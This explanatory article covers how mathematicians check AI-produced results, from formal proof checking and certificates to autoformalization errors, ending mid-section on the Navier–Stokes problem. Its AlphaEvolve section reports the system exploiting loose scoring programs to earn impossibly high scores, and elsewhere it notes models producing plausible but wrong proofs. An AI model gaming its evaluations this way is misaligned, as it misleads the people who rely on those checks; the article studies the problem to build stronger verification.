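# Verifying mathematical results that AI systems reach by non-human methods

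## What is being checked, and why reading the proof may not work

Verifying AI-generated mathematics means checking whether an AI system's answer or proof is correct. Often a mathematician can do this by reading the argument and either agreeing or finding the mistake. This isn't possible when the argument is too long or too strange for anyone to follow, or when the system gives an answer with no argument. Mathematicians met part of this problem decades ago, in the large computer proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Both theorems were early large tests of formal proof checking, which is now the strongest remedy.

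### Four kinds of output

A learned system is a program, usually a neural network, whose procedure comes from training rather than from a programmer. It may produce four different things for a mathematician, and the four-colour theorem provides an example of each. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour.

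The least a system can give is an answer, such as "yes, four colours always suffice" or a number, with no supporting argument. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that AI systems are getting better at guessing the answers to very complex questions without anything resembling a proof. They think mathematicians will need standard procedures for citing such guesses.

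A mathematical object is easier to check. Anyone can go along the borders of a coloured map and see whether any two neighbours match, however the colouring was produced. In research, the most important objects are often counterexamples, which are cases where a general claim fails. Some are harder to check than a map. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) lists among recent AI projects a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. For a set of points in the plane, the conjecture concerns how the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows with the number of points, so a counterexample has to be an infinite family of arrangements, and it needs its own proof.

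A written proof derives a statement from accepted ones, in ordinary mathematical language meant for human readers. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 for whole numbers a and b. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), so two odd numbers always add up to an even number. A million worked examples would not prove this, since the claim covers infinitely many pairs.

A formal proof states the same sort of argument in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Even the short proof above becomes longer when written this way, because it has to cite the rules for reordering a sum and taking out a common factor.

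### Learned systems and proof assistants

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training runs this calculation on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the output comes closer to the desired one. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, which is spread across all the weights. A large network has billions of them.

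A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Repeating this step produces a paragraph or a proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an agent as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can look up papers, run programs and revise its own drafts.

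A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs, and it follows a procedure that people wrote and can inspect. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, is the one most used with AI, though it is not itself AI. A user, human or machine, states a theorem in Lean's language and supplies a proof, often using tactics, which are small programs that write stretches of proof automatically. The kernel, a small part of the software, then accepts or rejects the finished proof. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, compares the kernel to an auditor who can check that the accounts balance without knowing the business. Some kernels are very small. The one in HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has ten rules of inference, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code, according to *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015).

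Formal proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, a shared library that held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by Rothgang's count of August 2026. Sixty reviewers look over contributions, and they can catch wrong definitions, which the kernel cannot. If a library defined "prime number" wrongly, the kernel would still accept valid proofs about the wrong numbers.

### What a referee relies on

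Journals mostly rely on a referee to read the paper. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and related letters to describe how this works. There is often only one referee. Referees seldom check a proof line by line. They focus on the "key places" where they expect the difficulty to lie, and on anything that looks suspicious. Authors deliberately leave out routine steps because a proof with every step would be too long to take in, but a serious error can hide in one of those gaps. In an earlier survey of 13 editors, which Greiffenhagen cites, only half expected a referee to check all the details.

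Refereeing works as well as it does because the referee can usually reconstruct what the author was thinking. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that when reading papers in a familiar field, he attended to the thoughts "between the lines", and that once the idea was clear, the formal setup was usually redundant. Klowden and Tao call the expert's first impression a "smell test". An argument passes when it has a visible strategy, shows where the real difficulty is, and resembles methods that have worked before. If a proof passes, a slip in it can probably be repaired.

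So a referee's confidence rests partly on the steps of a proof and partly on evidence about the process behind them. Learned systems make the evidence about process less reliable. Klowden and Tao point out that training pushes these systems towards text that looks like a correct proof, and that the result can appear flawless while containing an error a mathematician would have unlearned early, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Good style, which used to be weak evidence of competence, is hardly evidence at all when the writer is a language model.

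### Three senses of "non-human"

The calculation inside a network may be unlike anything a person would learn at school. Training rewards the expected outputs, however the network calculates them, so a network may add correctly without carrying digits as a child does. A referee has nothing to read if the network gives only an answer, and any reasons it writes out are a further output that may not describe the calculation that led to the answer.

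A method can also be non-human because its search is so large. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents, working for 88 hours, had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the run produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or something like 100 billion words. A reader of the resulting proof sees only the approach that worked, and there may be no author who can explain why the proof takes that approach. The steps may also look arbitrary. Klowden and Tao mention that proofs by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, for problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were formally correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. The amount of output also strains referees. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their own agents for a few weeks and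 estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months.

A proof may also be too long to check by reading. Xataka reports that the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of code, and Hindustan Times reports that the mathematician who posted it admits to not yet fully understanding it. A referee cannot find the key steps in a text that long without an outline of the argument, and spot checks can easily miss one bad case among millions.

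These properties do not always occur together. An enormous search may end in a two-page proof that any specialist can read, and a network whose internal calculation is bizarre may write a conventional textbook argument. In such cases, referees can judge the proof by checking its steps, though their intuition about whether it looks right will be less helpful.

### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

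A readable proof can still be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that stood for 11 years (Quanta Magazine, *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026). Kempe supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and took the smallest such map. A result of Leonhard Euler's implies that this map contains a region with at most five neighbours. Removing that region leaves a smaller map, which needs only four colours. Kempe then gave a method for swapping colours in the smaller map so that the region could be put back without a fifth colour, which would contradict the assumption. The method works when the region has up to four neighbours. With five, it can require two swaps, and Percy Heawood discovered that one swap may interfere with the other.

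In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken handled the five-neighbour case of the four colour theorem with a list of 1,482 larger configurations. Any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them, and a computer showed for each one that a smallest counterexample cannot contain it. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked in 1979 whether the four-colour proof was still a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, interpret him as holding that a traditional proof is convincing, formalizable and surveyable. Surveyable means roughly that a person can look the proof over and verify it. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, and belief in it depends on the empirical belief that a machine worked properly, much like trust in a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem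 was the first in mathematics that people know only through experience. Paul Teller replied that this confuses a proof with the checking of a proof, since an argument does not become a proof in some new sense just because a reader cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that calculation had always brought an empirical element into mathematics, whether a person or a machine did it.

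Teller seems right about the word "proof", and Tymoczko seems right about the grounds for belief. Someone who accepts a theorem because software accepted it depends on hardware, a program and whoever wrote down the statement. Secco and Pereira notice that Tymoczko used "survey" for two abilities, checking each step and taking in the whole proof. A proof assistant replaces the step-by-step checking but doesn't help a reader see why the steps together prove the theorem.

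The practical worry about the 1976 proof was programming error. Running the same code again is weak evidence, as Gonthier explained in *Formal Proof* (2008), because a repeat run is blind to the programmer's own mistakes. By 1997 other mathematicians had cut the list to 633 configurations, though the largest of these still involved about 20 million cases each. In 2005 Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem, text and computation together. The formal proof does not write out all those cases. Gonthier proved once that the program for testing configurations never passes a bad one, and then ran the program inside the proof assistant. (A new proof from March 2026 uses 8,202 configurations and still needs a computer.)

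Referees seriously tried to check a computer proof of the Kepler conjecture and gave up. The conjecture, from 1611, states that no packing of equal balls is denser than the cannonball pyramid, which fills about 74% of space. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the field had reason to be wary, because he had rebutted an earlier claimed proof with explicit counterexamples. In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof, which combined a long text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who declared themselves "99%" certain after four years. The many specific assertions they had examined in detail were essentially correct, but there were far too many to examine them all, and Hales writes that the referees eventually "became exhausted and quit". Full publication took nearly eight years.

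Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof, which a large international group finished in 2014. The formal statement fixes the radius of the balls at 1 and represents a packing by the set V of their centres. For every such V there must be a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres inside a sphere of radius r is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

The factor π/√18 is the 74% figure, and the term cr² allows for effects at the edge of the sphere, which matter less as r grows. The proof took an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. Checking one part of it, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

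Along the way the group corrected hundreds of small errors and one more significant one. Because they had also rewritten the argument to suit the proof assistant, Hales and colleagues decline to say that the original proof is free of error. The same caution applies when an AI system delivers both a written proof and a formal one, because the formal proof can establish the theorem even if the written one contains mistakes.

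### Is the result correct, and is the method reliable?

Appel, Haken and Hales used programs that people wrote. Gonthier could reason about the text of such a program and prove that it would never pass a bad configuration, which showed that the method was reliable on any configuration it was given. A learned system has only weights, with no such program text to reason from. Gonthier could settle together whether a result was correct and whether the method would be reliable on the next problem, but for a learned system these two questions usually need separate answers.

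Whether a result is correct and whether the system that produced it is reliable are separate questions. If a kernel accepts a proof of the right statement, the system's failed attempts, however many, do not count against the theorem. A system with an excellent record on test problems may still be wrong about the current one, especially if it lies outside the system's training distribution (the range and frequency of problems it was trained on). Researchers can assess reliability by testing the system on new problems and by studying its mechanism (the computation inside the network that produces the output). How they can check a single result depends on what the system provides.

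| Output | Checks on the result | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Recompute it by another route; compare it with known cases; ask for a certificate, extra data that makes the answer quick to check | Agreement on known cases may not extend to the new one |
| Mathematical object | Test directly whether it has the required properties | The properties tested may not be the ones the problem asks for |
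| Written proof | Expert refereeing; AI graders; translation into a formal proof | An omitted step may hide an error |
| Formal proof | Compare the formal statement with the intended one; run the kernel and an independent checker | The statement may mean something else; the checking software may have a fault |

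## Checking an answer without following how it was found

Suppose someone asks a learned system for a root of the polynomial

2x⁵ − 30x⁴ + 144x³ − 240x² + 142x − 210,

meaning a value of x that makes it zero, and the system answers 3. Putting 3 in place of x gives 486 − 2,430 + 3,888 − 2,160 + 426 − 210 = 0, so the answer is right. The system may have used a textbook method, a method nobody has seen before or a guess. It makes no difference, because whether 3 is a root depends only on 3 and on the polynomial.

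Checking a root is easier than finding one, and inventing a problem to fit known roots is easier still. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) chose the roots 3, 5 and 7, then multiplied out 2(x² + 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7) to get a polynomial that has them.

Substituting a number shows only whether that number is a root, so substituting 3 does not reveal that 5 and 7 are roots too. The factorised form shows that there are no other real roots, because a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, and x² + 1 is never zero for real x.

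### Differentiating a proposed integral

Integrating a function f symbolically means finding a formula for a function F whose derivative is f. This often takes ingenuity, but anyone can check a proposed F by differentiating it, which follows fixed rules. If a system proposes x sin x + cos x as an integral of x cos x, differentiating gives sin x + x cos x − sin x, which equals x cos x, so the answer is correct. In 2019 Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to integrate functions symbolically. They could produce training examples easily by choosing F first and differentiating it to get the problem.

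The derivative of a proposed integral of f may look nothing like f, so software has to decide whether their difference is zero everywhere. This is routine for polynomials, but Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide it in every case for formulas that freely combine sines, exponentials and absolute values. A correct integral can also give a wrong answer when someone uses it outside the range where it holds. For example, the derivative of −1/x is 1/x², but using −1/x to calculate the area under 1/x² between −1 and 1 gives −2, even though the curve is never negative. The calculation fails because both functions are undefined at zero. A model that passes the check on one integral may still fail it on the next.

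### Exact numbers and intervals

Computers usually calculate in floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. A checking program that works this way can accept an answer that is slightly wrong, because it can't distinguish two lengths that differ only in the twentieth digit. Exact arithmetic avoids the problem by storing a fraction such as 1/3 as a pair of whole numbers. These numbers tend to grow as the program runs, which slows the calculation.

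In interval arithmetic, the program stores two endpoints for each number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so that the true value always lies between them. It can also check infinitely many values at once. Take the claim that x² − x + 1 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Over that range x² lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [−1, 0], so the whole expression lies in [0, 2]. This doesn't prove the claim, because the interval includes 0. The estimate is loose because it lets x² and −x vary separately, and cutting the range in half tightens it. For x from 0 to ½ the expression lies in [½, 1¼], and for x from ½ to 1 it lies in [¼, 1½]. Both intervals contain only positive numbers, so the claim is proved. Testing separate values of x would have missed any dip below zero between them.

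### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns the same number of outputs, each calculated by a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume near a given point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

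On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map for which this fails. Akhil Mathew had suggested the question, and the AI model Claude Fable helped to find the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. For inputs x, y and z, the three outputs are

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

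f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Anyone who wants to confirm the counterexample has to show that the map sends different points to the same place and that its determinant is constant. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), as one can see at a glance. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

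f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

So this point has the same image, and so does (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

Checking the determinant takes more work. There are nine partial derivatives, one for the rate at which each output changes with each input. Someone has to write them in a 3 × 3 grid, apply the usual formula for a determinant and check that every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. A computer algebra system does this immediately. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of Mathematica code that carry out both parts of the check.

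*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, points out that a map of degree seven could have a determinant of degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and 1,329 of them have to vanish for the determinant to be constant (the post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip). A general polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

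Geometric explanations appeared within days. The one on What's new starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be written as such a product in three ways, which give the three points with the same image. If the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic, a small change to the factors doesn't mix them up, so the map is locally reversible. Nobody needed the explanation to accept the counterexample, but it made new counterexamples possible. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs further maps using a related picture, in which lines tangent to a curve sweep through space.

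Ramos and colleagues confirmed in the proof assistant Isabelle that the original map is a counterexample. They also proved that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every dimension above three. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### Random tests with a known chance of error

When the polynomials are much larger, multiplying out the determinant becomes impractical, but evaluating it at a few points is often enough. At x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, the nine derivatives of Alpöge's map are 13, 41 and 8 in the first row, 30, 52 and 12 in the second, and −4, −3 and −1 in the third. The determinant is −208 − 738 + 944, which is −2, as it should be.

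The Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows how strong this kind of evidence is. Let P be a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere, and choose a value for each variable independently and at random from a finite set S. Then P equals zero at the chosen values with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. (With one variable, this is the familiar fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots.) To test whether the determinant is always −2, let P be the determinant plus 2, which has degree at most 18, and draw the values from the whole numbers up to a billion. If the claim is false, it passes one test with probability at most 18 in a billion. The point (1, 1, 0) doesn't count as such a test, because it was chosen for convenience, not at random.

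Rūsiņš Freivalds found a similar test for products of square matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. If a system claims that the product is C, the checker can pick a random list r of n zeros and ones, calculate A(Br) and Cr, and compare them. This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

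For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system returns a matrix C that has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), so the check detects it.

A wrong product passes one such test with probability at most ½. To see why, suppose C has an error in column j of some row, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in that row by the size of the error, so at least one of the two values gives a nonzero discrepancy and reveals the error. With 20 independent random lists, a wrong product passes every test with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

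These bounds assume that the checker makes the random choices after the system has given its answer. A system that had the lists in advance could construct a wrong product that passes the check on all of them. One in a million is the chance that a given wrong product passes. The chance that an accepted product is wrong also depends on how often the system makes mistakes.

### Certificates, and models trained to supply them

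Is 24 the greatest common divisor of 120 and 168, the largest whole number that divides both? Since 120 = 5 · 24 and 168 = 7 · 24, it certainly divides both. But 12 would pass the same test. What remains is to rule out anything larger, and one equation is enough:

24 = 3 · 120 − 2 · 168.

Any number that divides both 120 and 168 also divides 3 × 120 − 2 × 168 = 24, so no common divisor can be larger than 24. The multipliers 3 and −2 are a certificate for the answer. We also need to check that 24 divides both numbers, because 48 = 168 − 120 can be written as a similar combination but doesn't divide 120.

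Euclid's method finds the multipliers, though the checker doesn't have to know how it works. Dividing 168 by 120 leaves 48, and dividing 120 by 48 leaves 24, which divides 48 exactly. Working backwards gives 24 = 120 − 2 · 48 = 120 − 2 · (168 − 120), which simplifies to the equation above.

In this example, finding the answer is easy anyway. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) sets a stricter standard for a certificate, requiring the check to take less computation than any known way of finding the answer. The program that finds the answer then does not need to be reliable. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes methods in which that program uses randomness or approximate numbers while the checker computes exactly.

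Neural networks can also learn to produce certificates. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a "self-proving model", which gives an answer and then proves it correct to a separate checking program. One example is a transformer that outputs a greatest common divisor together with its two multipliers. A network's average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct answer for a particular pair of numbers, and accuracy can vary with the divisor. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) reports that small transformers trained on uniformly drawn pairs correctly predicted at most 38 of the first 100 greatest common divisors.

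A proof can be a conversation, which computer scientists call an interactive proof. A verifier with limited computing power sends random challenges to a prover, whose power may be unlimited. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives two properties the exchange must have. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that a prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false statement, however it cheats.

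Soundness is a property of the verifier, so it holds for every input and every model, including a badly trained one. The model answers correctly and proves its answers only with high probability over some distribution of inputs. A self-proving model may well fail on an unusual input, but the verifier will then almost certainly reject the answer. MIT lecture slides on the work list two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model is trained to imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own exchanges with the verifier, and training reinforces the ones that the verifier accepts.

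This approach works only if someone already knows how to check answers to the problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that self-proving models rely on a fixed verifier that people specify by hand, and that the classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly. A person who questions a chatbot about its answer can make mistakes, so the theory's guarantee doesn't apply there.

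### Lyapunov functions from a transformer

A dynamical system is a rule for how some quantities change over time, such as the positions and speeds of three planets. An equilibrium of the system is stable if every solution that starts close enough to it stays close forever. Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that an equilibrium is stable if there is a function V that behaves roughly like energy. With the equilibrium at the origin, V must be zero there and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and never increase along a solution. In symbols, the last condition is ∇V · f ≤ 0, where f gives the rate of change of each quantity and ∇V lists the slopes of V.

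For the system x′ = −x + y, y′ = −x − y, for example, one can try V = x² + y². Its rate of change is 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y), which simplifies to −2x² − 2y². This is never positive, so the system is stable. Nobody has a general method for finding V.

Alfarano and colleagues trained transformers to guess a Lyapunov function V, which proves that a system is stable. They made most of the training examples by choosing V first and then building a system to suit it. With 50 guesses per system, their best model found a valid function for 10.1% of randomly generated polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 2.1% for the best existing tool. For non-polynomial systems, where no algorithm is known, the success rate was 12.7%. Many random systems are unstable and have no such function, so the highest possible score is unknown. Even a low success rate is useful because the checker rejects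 wrong guesses.

For polynomial systems, the checker tries to write −∇V · f as a sum of squares of polynomials, which can't be negative. In the small example above it is 2x² + 2y², so the squares are visible. The checker does the same for V minus a small positive polynomial, to check that V is positive. The squares serve as a certificate. For other systems, Alfarano and colleagues used a numerical test and a program called dReal, which works with intervals. The guarantee from dReal covers a chosen ball around the origin, so the evidence that V works further out is weaker.

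Checkers sometimes run out of time before giving an answer. On functions already known to be correct, the interval-based checker did so in 17.4% of cases with a ten-minute limit and in 5.9% with a one-hour limit. The sum-of-squares checker did somewhat better, and neither checker rejected a correct function. Alfarano and colleagues counted every unanswered case as a failure, so the true success rates may be higher than reported.

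### How AlphaEvolve exploited loose checks

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs over repeated rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better programs in a collection, each new program searches for a mathematical object, and a scoring program supplied by the user rates what it finds. The highest-scoring programs go on to the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. By the count in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them and equalled it in 36.

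Because this kind of search tries millions of candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, it tends to select the ones whose scores are most wrong. A mathematician who tries ten sensible candidates may never come across a flaw in the scoring program.

That happened with the first problem the group tried. The aim is to find a function of a given total size whose smallest overlap with a copy of itself, shifted by any distance from 0 to 1, is as large as possible. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could submit any function. Sooner or later it always submitted one so irregular that the estimate failed and the score came out impossibly high. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only bounded functions made of flat steps of fixed width. The overlaps of such functions can be calculated exactly.

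Another problem, from Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, recalls that the scoring program at first treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot, so the program counted different distances as equal. The group then fixed the polygon's width and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, which penalized crowding the corners together. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at equal distance from it, but none with four.

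In a third problem, the mistake lay in the mathematics of the score, so exact arithmetic would not have helped. The problem was to find how few triangles a network can contain for a given density of links. The group plotted 100 networks as points on a graph, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded AlphaEvolve for making the area underneath small. The group noticed the mistake because AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the curve that mathematicians had already proved to be the minimum. Parts of that curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can cut below it, into a region that no network can reach. The group replaced the straight lines with lines that provably never fall below the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct answer. If the minimum had been unknown, the false record might have been much harder to spot.

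The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a series of separate positions, and a sofa could pass through a wall between two of them. So the group counted only the parts it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, this gave a volume of at least 1.81. The group estimates the sofa's full volume at 1.84 and that of the best earlier design at about 1.77, so the new sofa appears to be larger even if its volume is only 1.81.

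Strict checks take longer. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point check, which let some errors through, with a slower one that used exact fractions. An approximate search sometimes leads to an exact result. In the kissing problem, the aim is to make as many equal balls as possible touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, with a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰. A mathematical argument then shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

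### Claims with no short certificate

The arrangement of 593 balls proves that 593 will fit, but it doesn't settle whether 594 will. The best proved upper limit is 868. Ruling out 594 would take a proof that covers every possible arrangement, which a single example can't provide.

Claims about all whole numbers have the same difficulty. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41 · 41. The 40 successes did not prove that the next case would work, and its failure refutes the claim that the formula always gives a prime. A general claim sometimes has a short certificate. For example, writing a polynomial as a sum of squares shows that it is never negative. But there is no reason to expect every true statement to have such a certificate, and finding one can be as hard as finding any other proof.

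Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. They scored AlphaEvolve's programs only on values of n that are perfect squares. One program was optimal for every perfect square they tried but unreliable for other values of n.

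They had more success with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction in a geometry with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve proposed constructions meant to work for infinitely many prime numbers p, and another Google system, Deep Think, derived formulas for their sizes, with proofs. In three dimensions, the group compared a formula with the actual sizes for several primes. They matched, which gave the group some confidence. To be certain, they had AlphaProof turn one of the proofs into a formal proof in Lean. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare, and the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

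## Making sure the formal version says what was claimed

A kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so it can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone who receives a formal proof from an AI system has to compare the formal statement with the original claim before relying on the kernel's result.

*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of course notes, splits autoformalization into writing a formal statement and finding a formal proof of it. Finding the proof takes a great deal of search, but the kernel can check the result. Writing the statement takes judgement, because the kernel can't check whether it means the same thing as the original. According to the notes, AlphaProof's training curriculum included about a million automatically translated competition problems, far more than anyone could compare with the originals.

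### Four ways to prove the wrong theorem

A translator may leave out a hypothesis. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Without "greater than 2" the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. An AI system asked to settle the shorter statement could return a correct refutation that has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

Boundary cases cause trouble because functions in Lean return a value for every input, including inputs that ordinary mathematics excludes. Mathlib sets both 1/0 and log 0 to 0. The statement "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is therefore false in ordinary mathematics but can be proved in one line in Lean by taking x = 0. In an example from the course notes, the formula exp(½ log x) equals √x for every positive x, but at x = 0 Lean evaluates it as exp(0), which is 1, whereas √0 is 0.

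A definition may fit only trivial objects. Suppose someone wants to study functions that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|^½ but types the exponent as 2 instead of ½. The function can now change by at most h² over a distance h, so its average slope is at most h. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere, and the function must be constant. It is then easy to prove that every such function is bounded, although √|x| is a counterexample under the intended definition.

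The assumptions may also contradict each other. The course notes give a Lean theorem that a number p is odd if p is prime and p = 4. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem never applies, but the kernel still accepts it because anything follows from a contradiction.

In January 2026, contributors to Freeman's *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026), a thread on the Lean community's forum, found errors like these in a published formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth fluid flow can break down. The formal version offered two alternatives: smooth solutions last forever, or some solution breaks down. The first required a solution's end time to equal infinity, but the definition made the end time an ordinary real number, so the first alternative could never hold.

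The second alternative failed because the definition included the fluid's intended region only as a default value, which anyone could replace with the empty set. Every equation holds on the empty set, because there is no point where it could fail, so any solution could "continue" past its end time. Mirek Olšák posted proofs a few lines long that both alternatives are false. In the real problem, one of them must be true, because either some flow breaks down or none does.

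### Four checks on a statement

The simplest protection is to have someone other than the prover write the statement. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposes "challenge files", in which a trusted party states a theorem in Lean and leaves the proof blank. A comparison tool can then confirm that a submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published Lean versions of that year's olympiad problems and argued that AI systems reporting Lean results should all prove the same version, so that people can compare the results. Rute warns that the trusted party's statement may itself be wrong. One of the two collections that Rute described as close to suitable contained the broken Navier–Stokes statement, whose flaw forum users exposed five days later.

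Someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* states the problem in Lean, with a comment on nearly every clause. It expresses incompressibility by requiring the divergence of the velocity, the net outflow at each point, to be zero. Where a function has no derivative, Lean sets the derivative to zero, so a flow with a sudden jump meets this requirement at the jump. Another clause rules the jump out by requiring the velocity to be smooth. A reader has to check the two clauses together to see that the first is not an error and why the second matters.

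Proving known consequences of a definition can expose mistakes that reading misses. Google DeepMind's file includes small lemmas showing that the divergence of a constant flow is zero, and that the divergence of a sum is the sum of the divergences wherever both flows are differentiable. These are weak tests, because a faulty definition that always returned 0 would pass them all. A better test is to check the flow whose velocity at each point x is x itself, which should have divergence 3 in three dimensions. A good test of a whole statement is to find an object that meets all its conditions. Trying to prove in the broken version that a fluid at rest stays at rest for ever would have revealed that no solution could have an infinite end time.

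Finally, a second person can formalise the claim without looking at the first version, and someone can then try to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. If they aren't, the attempt will fail, usually near the point where they differ. This works less well when both people start from an incomplete text. For example, the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem was incomplete in one place.

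### OpenAI's theorem and the official problem

Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, sets out the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for it. The velocity u and pressure p of an incompressible fluid satisfy

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f  and  ∇ · u = 0.

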